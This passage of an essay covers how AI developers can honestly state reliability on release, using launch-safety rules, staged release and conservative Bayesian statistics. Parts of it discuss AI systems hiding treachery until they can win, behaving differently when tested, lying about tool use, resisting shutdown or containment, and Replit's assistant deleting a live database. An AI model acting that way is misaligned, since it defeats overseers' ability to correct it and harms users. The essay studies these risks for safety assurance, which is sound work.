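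These cases show that repair mechanisms can fail and that good tests can miss a fatal fault. Yudkowsky chose them as examples of failure, so they can't show how often first tries fail. Viking 1 even succeeded at first, landing safely and working for six years before the fatal update. The launch record is a better guide. Many first flights succeeded, but even experienced developers have lost roughly a quarter of theirs, and those odds would be unacceptable for human survival. Surviving the first dangerous system would not end the risk. If developers released 100 such systems, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether would be about 37%.

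A critic quoted in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* objects that the lack of a second try is not enough to make the case, and that the argument also depends on people learning far less from safe experiments in AI than in other kinds of engineering. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something from earlier systems but doubts that they can learn enough. They therefore disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones. A review in Lawfare similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open.

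### Will the early failures be small enough to survive?

Several people quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay expect useful warnings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures."

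Marks's suggestion can be put into numbers. Suppose a system would betray its makers if it could win, and that it gives itself away in a fraction s of tests. After n tests in which it does nothing wrong,

odds of treachery = starting odds × (1 − s)ⁿ

If treachery and honesty seemed equally likely at the start, and a treacherous system has a 1% chance of slipping in each test, then 300 clean tests reduce the probability of treachery from 50% to about 5%. If the chance of slipping is 0.01%, the same tests reduce it only to 49%. If a treacherous system never slips, the tests don't change the probability. So gradual progress helps if treacherous systems go through a clumsy stage and developers look hard enough to catch them in it.

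Evidence from current models supports both sides. GPT-6 Astra often mentioned being tested, which supports the claim that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to deployment. But Apollo Research could read those mentions, so the model had not hidden its awareness from the testers. Such signs may become harder to find, since Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did.

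Safety researchers have long argued about whether small failures predict large ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce severe ones in proportion. Critics reply that the ratio differs between hazards and that severe accidents often have separate causes. In March 2005 an overfilled distillation tower caused an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City that killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe, but injuries such as slips and falls have little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower.

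The cases in rocketry and driving suggest that minor failures predict a severe one when both have the same cause. Eroded seals gave warning of the Challenger accident, as earlier foam strikes did of Columbia's. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of harmful answers, which were fairly accurate, also relied on near misses of the same kind as the failure they were predicting. Ariane 5 had no such warning, because Ariane 4's flight path never triggered the fault.

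Cruise's falling disengagement rate did not predict its pedestrian accident, because the accident and the disengagements had different causes. For the same reason, analysts should not combine disengagements and crashes into one count. Suppose a company reports 100 disengagements and one crash in a million miles, then 40 disengagements and three crashes in the next million. The combined count falls from 101 to 43, although crashes have tripled.

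Developers learn the most from small AI failures when they can trace the cause. If a model lies about having used a tool because its training rewarded confident answers, the same training could produce a more damaging lie later, and correcting that training could prevent both. A count of wrong dates and broken links is much weaker evidence about whether a model would resist being shut down.

Even a good warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. Yudkowsky compares the problem to the Maginot Line, the French border forts that German troops bypassed in 1940. The troops arrived one unit after another, but France could not rebuild its defences after the first unit arrived and before the second did. AI capabilities are growing so quickly that developers may have to apply the lesson from one system when the next is already in training.

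### Do repairs carry over to stronger systems?

Developers hope the methods that fix today's models will also work on tomorrow's. SpaceX's Starship rocket is an encouraging precedent, because it succeeded on its first orbital attempt after a series of suborbital flights. Those earlier flights were a fair test of much of the final mission because they used the same kind of vehicle in similar conditions. SpaceX could also accept losing the vehicles.

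The record is less encouraging where conditions changed. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5, and OpenAI's test prompts, which were based on earlier models' failures, were a poor guide to how later models would change. Progress on one kind of failure does not guarantee progress on another, since newer language models break fewer rules but are hardly more consistent.

All of this evidence comes from systems that people could still switch off. It suggests that repairs carry over fairly well between similar systems and poorly when something important changes. A model becoming able to overpower its makers would be an important change, but nobody has evidence of how much it would matter. So Yudkowsky's premise about weaker systems is plausible but untested. It is also possible that a powerful AI would fail in a way people could survive and learn from, such as cheating on its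 tasks without trying to seize power.

### What staged release can and cannot do

A developer can release a system to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The number of failures before the withdrawal is roughly

failure probability × uses per day × days until withdrawal

OpenAI took three days to begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses and its developer reacts as quickly, a trial with 10,000 uses a day will produce about three failures. A full release with 10 million uses a day will produce about 3,000, although the developer learns that the fault exists in either case.

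Staged deployment limits the damage from each failure but doesn't prevent failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that completes its first stage without a failure has only a one-in-ten chance of still having none when its total use has grown tenfold. Each expansion is likely to bring new failures, so people must be able to survive the failures at every stage.

Developers can also gradually expand what a system is allowed to do. An agent can begin by suggesting refunds, then pay small ones, and eventually handle large ones. Waymo began on surface streets and added freeways later, so it could withdraw from freeways when problems arose there and keep its other services running.

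Developers cannot always withdraw or correct a system after releasing it. Many of the computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 could not restart properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Staged release is also a weak answer to Yudkowsky and Soares if their premises are right. Having fewer users reduces the harm only if harm grows with use. An AI able to overpower its makers might need only one copy and one opportunity, which could come during internal testing, before any release. Unlike a rocket's termination system, which the rocket doesn't try to disable, the barrier developers would need must work even when the AI is trying to get past it.

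### Contained failures in today's systems

The FAA's rules include a practical definition of a contained failure. Damage during a test does not count as a mishap if the operator discussed the possibility with the FAA beforehand, nobody was killed or seriously injured, no outside property was damaged and no hazardous debris left the agreed area. Similar distinctions apply to AI systems already in use:

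| | Contained | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | One customer receives a wrong refund | An update gives every customer the same wrong refund |
| Detection | Staff compare each payment with a price list | A patient follows bad advice at home and nobody links the harm to the system |
| Reversal | Staff restore a deleted file from a backup | The agent publishes private records that strangers then copy |
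| Control | Staff hold the backups and the off switch on a separate system | The agent can change its own permissions, logs or backups |

A developer may be able to repair a system after a failure without being able to undo the harm it caused. If an agent gives one patient fatal advice, the developer can still investigate, repair the system and improve its reliability, but the patient is dead. The FAA's limit sets in advance how much harm of this kind is allowed.

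The same kind of failure can be repairable in one case and permanent in another. When Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database, the harm depended on whether there was a copy the assistant could not reach. Making the assistant less likely to delete data would lower the chance of a loss, while a separate backup limits the loss even if the assistant is far less reliable than expected.

An airline can limit how much its AI booking agent pays out in wrong refunds by having separate software cap each refund at $200 and stop the agent after 100 refunds a day. The airline can then lose at most $20,000 a day this way, even if every refund is wrong. This limit holds however unreliable the agent is, as long as the software enforces the caps, so the airline has to test that software separately and make sure the agent can't tamper with it.

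## What can a developer honestly state on release day?

A cap on refunds limits an airline's losses, but the airline will still ask how often the booking agent gets a refund wrong. On release day, the developer can base its answer on the record of earlier systems and its own test results. US launch regulators have a procedure for using earlier records, and software reliability researchers have developed a cautious way to combine such a record with test results.

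### Starting from earlier vehicles

Under the US launch regulation, the failure estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights must take similar earlier vehicles into account. The FAA's draft circular describes one way to choose them. The operator sets criteria for similarity, then collects and scores the flights that meet them. The operator can also weight each flight from 0 to 1 by how closely its vehicle resembles the new one.

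The operator should then check that the groups it has chosen really differ. For this, the circular describes each group with a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each failure probability is. The curve has two parameters:

α = failures + 0.5

β = successes + 0.5

The estimated failure rate is the average of a beta distribution, α / (α + β), where α is the number of failures plus one half and β is the number of successes plus one half. Adding the halves keeps the estimate from ever being exactly 0 or 1. For the riskiest group of new operators, with 10 failures in 14 flights, the estimate is 10.5/15, or 70%. For the other new operators, with 9 failures in 53 flights, it is 9.5/54, or 18%. Adding the halves changes these figures by about one percentage point, while choosing a different group can change the estimate fourfold.

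The FAA's 2005 guide uses a more pessimistic starting estimate, the upper end of a 60% confidence interval. The true failure probability should exceed this limit only about one time in five. The limit is 86% for new developers, who had 8 failures in 11 attempts, and 40% for experienced developers, who had 5 in 18. In 2000 the agency had proposed a fixed failure probability of 31% for the first 15 flights of any vehicle, but it later decided that method was too rigid.

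### Which earlier systems resemble an AI model?

An AI developer can start by counting how many earlier releases turned out to fail no more often than some stated limit. Counting the releases that had at least one failure is less useful. A rocket flight either succeeds or fails, but a model that handles millions of requests will certainly fail on some of them, so that count would include every release.

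Suppose the booking agent's developer has released ten similar agents, and audits in service show that five of them failed on no more than 1 request in 10,000. The FAA's formula gives a 50% chance (5.5/11) that the next one will meet that standard. If the developer had released four agents and none had met it, the chance would be 10% (0.5/5). For a company with no earlier releases, the formula gives 50% (0.5/1), which is higher than for the company whose four agents all missed the standard. This 50% reflects a lack of information, so a new company should use other companies' records instead.

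By the rule of three, confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a single release takes about 30,000 audited requests without a failure. An airline that handles 20,000 refunds a week could audit that many in two weeks, but a specialised medical system might never serve that many patients.

The circular also says that earlier flights become less relevant when a rocket has an entirely new stage or combines proven stages that have never flown together, but not when its guidance algorithm is refined. By analogy, a new base model is like a new stage, and connecting an old model to new tools is like combining proven stages for the first time. The analogy fails for small changes, because rewording a prompt can affect a model's behaviour in ways that nobody can trace. The FAA also wants experience to be of a similar scale and technology, so amateur flights don't count as experience for orbital rockets.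 Likewise, a good record with chatbots that only answer questions would be weak evidence about an agent that pays out money.

The system most similar to a new one is usually the version it replaces. For cases where nobody can quantify absolute safety, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "marginal" claim that the new system is at least as safe as the previous version. This claim informs customers only if they know how the previous version performed. Even then, it needs a margin for differences between versions, because GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour typically differed from its predecessor's by a factor of about 1.5.

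A developer can easily pick a favourable reference class after seeing the results. To guard against this, it can name the class before testing and also publish the estimate for at least one less favourable class.

### The least favourable prior

The reference class gives the developer an initial confidence, which they can update with test results using Bayes' theorem. But this requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has enough evidence to specify one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that filling in the unsupported parts of the prior for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can dominate the result when there are few or no failures in testing.

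In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "50% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one least favourable to the reliability claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

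Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the higher limit the developer wants to claim. A system with failure probability p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible p by (1 − p)ⁿ. The confidence in the claim is then the share of the resulting total that comes from values of p at or below b.

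A pessimist who wants to make that share as small as possible has to place two amounts of probability:

1. The amount θ must go at or below ε. The pessimist puts all of it exactly at ε, where a system that supports the claim is least likely to pass the tests.
2. The remaining 1 − θ must go above ε. Anywhere up to b, it would support the claim. The pessimist therefore puts it just above b, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of passing anyway.

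The result is

worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the booking agent's developer starts with 50% confidence in 1 in 10,000, sees 3,000 clean tests and wants to claim 1 in 1,000. A system at 1 in 10,000 would pass with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.741. A system at 1 in 1,000 would pass with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0497. So

worst-case confidence = (0.5 × 0.741) / (0.5 × 0.741 + 0.5 × 0.0497) = 0.94

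With an initial confidence of 10%, it is

(0.1 × 0.741) / (0.1 × 0.741 + 0.9 × 0.0497) = 0.62

In both cases the tests multiply the odds by 0.741/0.0497, or about 15, so even odds become about 15 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 become about 15 to 9.

| Initial confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 8,373 |
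| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 99% | 830 |

The rule of three gives about 3,000 tests for 95% confidence, regardless of the assessor's initial belief. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that this 95% describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true, given the initial belief. A Bayesian assessment can therefore require much less testing or much more. Zhao and colleagues show that Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death falls to 69 million for an assessor who begins with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million for one who begins with 10%.

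The method also limits how strong a claim can be. If the developer's initial statement is only that the failure probability is likely to be at most 1 in 10,000, no number of clean tests will support a claim of 1 in 100,000, because the pessimist can always suppose that the true figure is exactly 1 in 10,000. To claim more, the developer has to justify a stronger initial statement.

Under conservative Bayesian inference, a single failure can drastically reduce the confidence a developer can claim. Version 3.1 of the booking agent failed once in 5,000 tests, which is enough for a classical claim of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The Bayesian calculation also requires the developer to state the agent's lowest possible failure probability. The pessimist now places the probability θ at that value, because an agent that reliable would hardly ever fail in 5,000 tests. With θ at 50%, the worst-case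 confidence in 1 in 1,000 is only 13% if the lowest possible failure probability is 1 in 1,000,000, and 59% if it is 1 in 100,000.

Few people would believe that an agent fails either once in a million requests or once in a thousand, with nothing in between. The 13% is therefore a lower limit on reasonable confidence, which the developer can raise by defending more detailed beliefs about the failure rate. Whether a prior is conservative depends on the data, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who reuse the worst-case prior from a different question will get overly optimistic results.

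### When more clean tests lower confidence

The calculation so far assumes that the tests are independent and that somebody would notice a failure. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence. Tests without failures raise confidence in the claim at first, but after enough of them confidence starts to fall, because such a long run of successes suggests that the test cases might be unusually easy or the checkers might be missing failures.

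In a simplified version, suppose the booking agent's developer again has 50% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but also sees a 5% chance that the agent fails to meet the claimed limit in a way the tests cannot reveal. Such an agent passes every test, so the formula's denominator gains a constant 0.05, and the share for bad systems that the tests can reveal falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

| Clean tests | Worst-case confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
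|---|---|
| 3,000 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 79% |
| 30,000 | 33% |

An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If it passes them all, faulty tests become a more likely explanation than a good agent, so confidence in the agent falls. This decline depends on the pessimist's assumption that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not decline if the software might have no faults. They accept that possibility for a simple reactor protection system, but not for the learned software in a self-driving car.

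The records also need to show which type of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The booking agent's developer should therefore record forbidden refunds and wrongly refused refunds separately.

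Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much of an old version's record counts towards a new one. In their example, a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles without a death, just enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% certainty, another 170 million.

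The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles the first version needed on its own. The first version had a direct argument for its safety, with 90% initial confidence, whereas the second relies on the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the first. A developer that has changed the system a lot may therefore do better to make a fresh safety argument for the new version.

### Confidence in a whole argument

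Tests work well for wrong refunds because testers can define and count them. Tests help less with a claim such as "this model will not enable a major cyberattack". Developers have begun to write safety cases for such claims, a practice that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case: the claim that a developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring had to detect the attack within a day, staff had to revise the safety case within five days, and the developer had to switch off the model within one more day. Each of these three steps needed evidence and a reason to think the evidence was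 relevant. With one more assumption to join the steps, the argument had seven components.

If all seven are necessary and independent, the confidence in the claim is their product. With illustrative figures that included 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence on the three steps, it came to about 20%. To reach 95%, each component would need

0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

or 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence in statements about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. They also noted that 95% might be too low for the most serious harms.

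There are good reasons to distrust confidence figures calculated by multiplying probabilities. Splitting one vague assumption into five explicit ones makes the argument clearer but lowers the calculated confidence, because there are more numbers to multiply. The components are rarely independent, since the same team and budget may support both the monitoring and the shutdown. The probabilities are also judgments. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts so that others could reproduce the estimates, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, especially if the models share the same mistaken assumptions.

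Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, argue that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates this position. A developer could instead report how many of the identified doubts it has resolved, such as six out of eight, an approach covered in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). This count is easy to check but can mislead, because just one of the two remaining doubts might defeat the whole argument.

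The calculation is still useful for finding weak points. Raising the 60% component to 99% would increase the total by about two-thirds, while raising the 90% component to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. Barrett and colleagues concluded that producing the estimates can improve a safety case even when the final figure is not credible.

A safety case can also be written merely to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of a finished model, whereas aircraft engineers base their argument on decisions made throughout the design and use tests as one part of it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks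 from the start of development.

### What developers publish now

In its unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an adequate understanding of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised its clarity but found that it did not define "severe harm". They had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. The case applied to "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000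 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth. CrowdStrike's faulty update involved no stealth, and it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other example, the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because its loss of more than $460 million after installing faulty code in 2012 falls short of their own financial threshold.

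The expiry date was another problem. According to the reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below a warning threshold, so will any model developed before the next scheduled test. But DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the safety case, such as situational awareness, because they also make a model more useful. The case should therefore name the observations that would invalidate it, as well as a fixed expiry date.

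A later assessment, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reports that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported its stronger claims about what the model could not do. It also gives no confidence figure for its own example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, because that case is still too immature.

OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy is closer to a checkable reliability claim, because it specifies a failure, a unit of exposure and a rate. But it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

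Outsiders often lack the material to check stronger claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts published claims into five types and lists what a reviewer would need to check each. Checking claims that compare a trained model with its base model, for example, requires the reward model (which scores answers during training) and the evaluation software, but developers almost never release either. Reviewers can get closer access, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind's reviewers describe those reviews as the work most similar to their own, although they had only limited contact with the developer.

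### A model statement

Consider version 4.0 of the fictional booking agent, which has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. An overclaim might read:

> Version 4.0 completed 3,000 test requests without a single error. Airlines can trust it with every customer.

The first sentence is true, but the second does not follow from it, because a clean test does not rule out failures and this one covered only refunds. An uninformative underclaim might read:

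> Version 4.0 can make mistakes. Please check important information.

This is true of an agent that fails once in a million requests and of one that fails on every second request. It also leaves the checking to customers, who may not know the refund policy. A more honest and useful statement would be:

> Version 4.0, with its current model, prompt and tools, handles refund requests in English from this airline's customers. A failure is a refund that policy forbids, a refusal of a refund that policy allows, or an amount that is wrong by more than one dollar. We claim fewer than one failure per 1,000 requests, which could still mean almost 20 failures a week at 20,000 requests a week. We ran the agent on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those that customers sent to version 3.1 last quarter. Staff checked every result and found no failures. An agent that failed once in 1,000 requests would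 pass this test about 5% of the time. Five of our ten earlier releases failed no more than once in 10,000 requests, but ten is a small number, so before testing we gave version 4.0 only a one-in-three chance of doing as well. Given that estimate and the test result, there is at least an 88% chance that our claim is true, provided that the requests represent future use, the tests are independent and staff missed no failures. The claim does not cover customers who try to deceive the agent, or rare but serious failures such as deleting a booking or revealing personal data. We saw no such serious failures, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that they are rare enough. Separate software blocks any refund above $200. The claim expires after 90 days, or immediately if the model, prompt, tools or refund policy change. We will review it if two failures occur within 667 requests of each other. Our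 head of payments is responsible for that review and for the risks that the claim excludes.

The one-in-three chance follows the FAA's cautious practice of starting from the upper limit on the probability of failure. For five failures in ten flights, the table in its 2005 guide gives a limit of 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of success. Multiplying those odds of 33 to 67 by about 15 gives a worst-case confidence of 88%. Starting from the simple average of 50% would have given 94%.

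The figure of 667 also comes from rocketry. The FAA's draft circular suggests that an operator review its method if the number of flights between the two latest failures is less than

1 / (1.5 × predicted failure probability)

With a predicted probability of 0.001, a failure within the next 667 requests triggers a review. If the agent actually fails once in 10,000 requests, the next failure has a 6% chance of triggering a review. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is 49%. A failure that triggers a review does not by itself show that the claim is false.

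Richard and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for any uncertainty that testing cannot remove, and setting expiry conditions for it. They think people have to keep deciding whether to use an agent while it is in service.

The airline doesn't have to accept the developer's starting confidence. If it thinks version 4.0 differs too much from the ten earlier releases, it can start from 10% instead, and the same 3,000 tests will give a worst-case confidence of 62%. It could then ask for 2,710 more clean tests, which would raise the figure to 95%.
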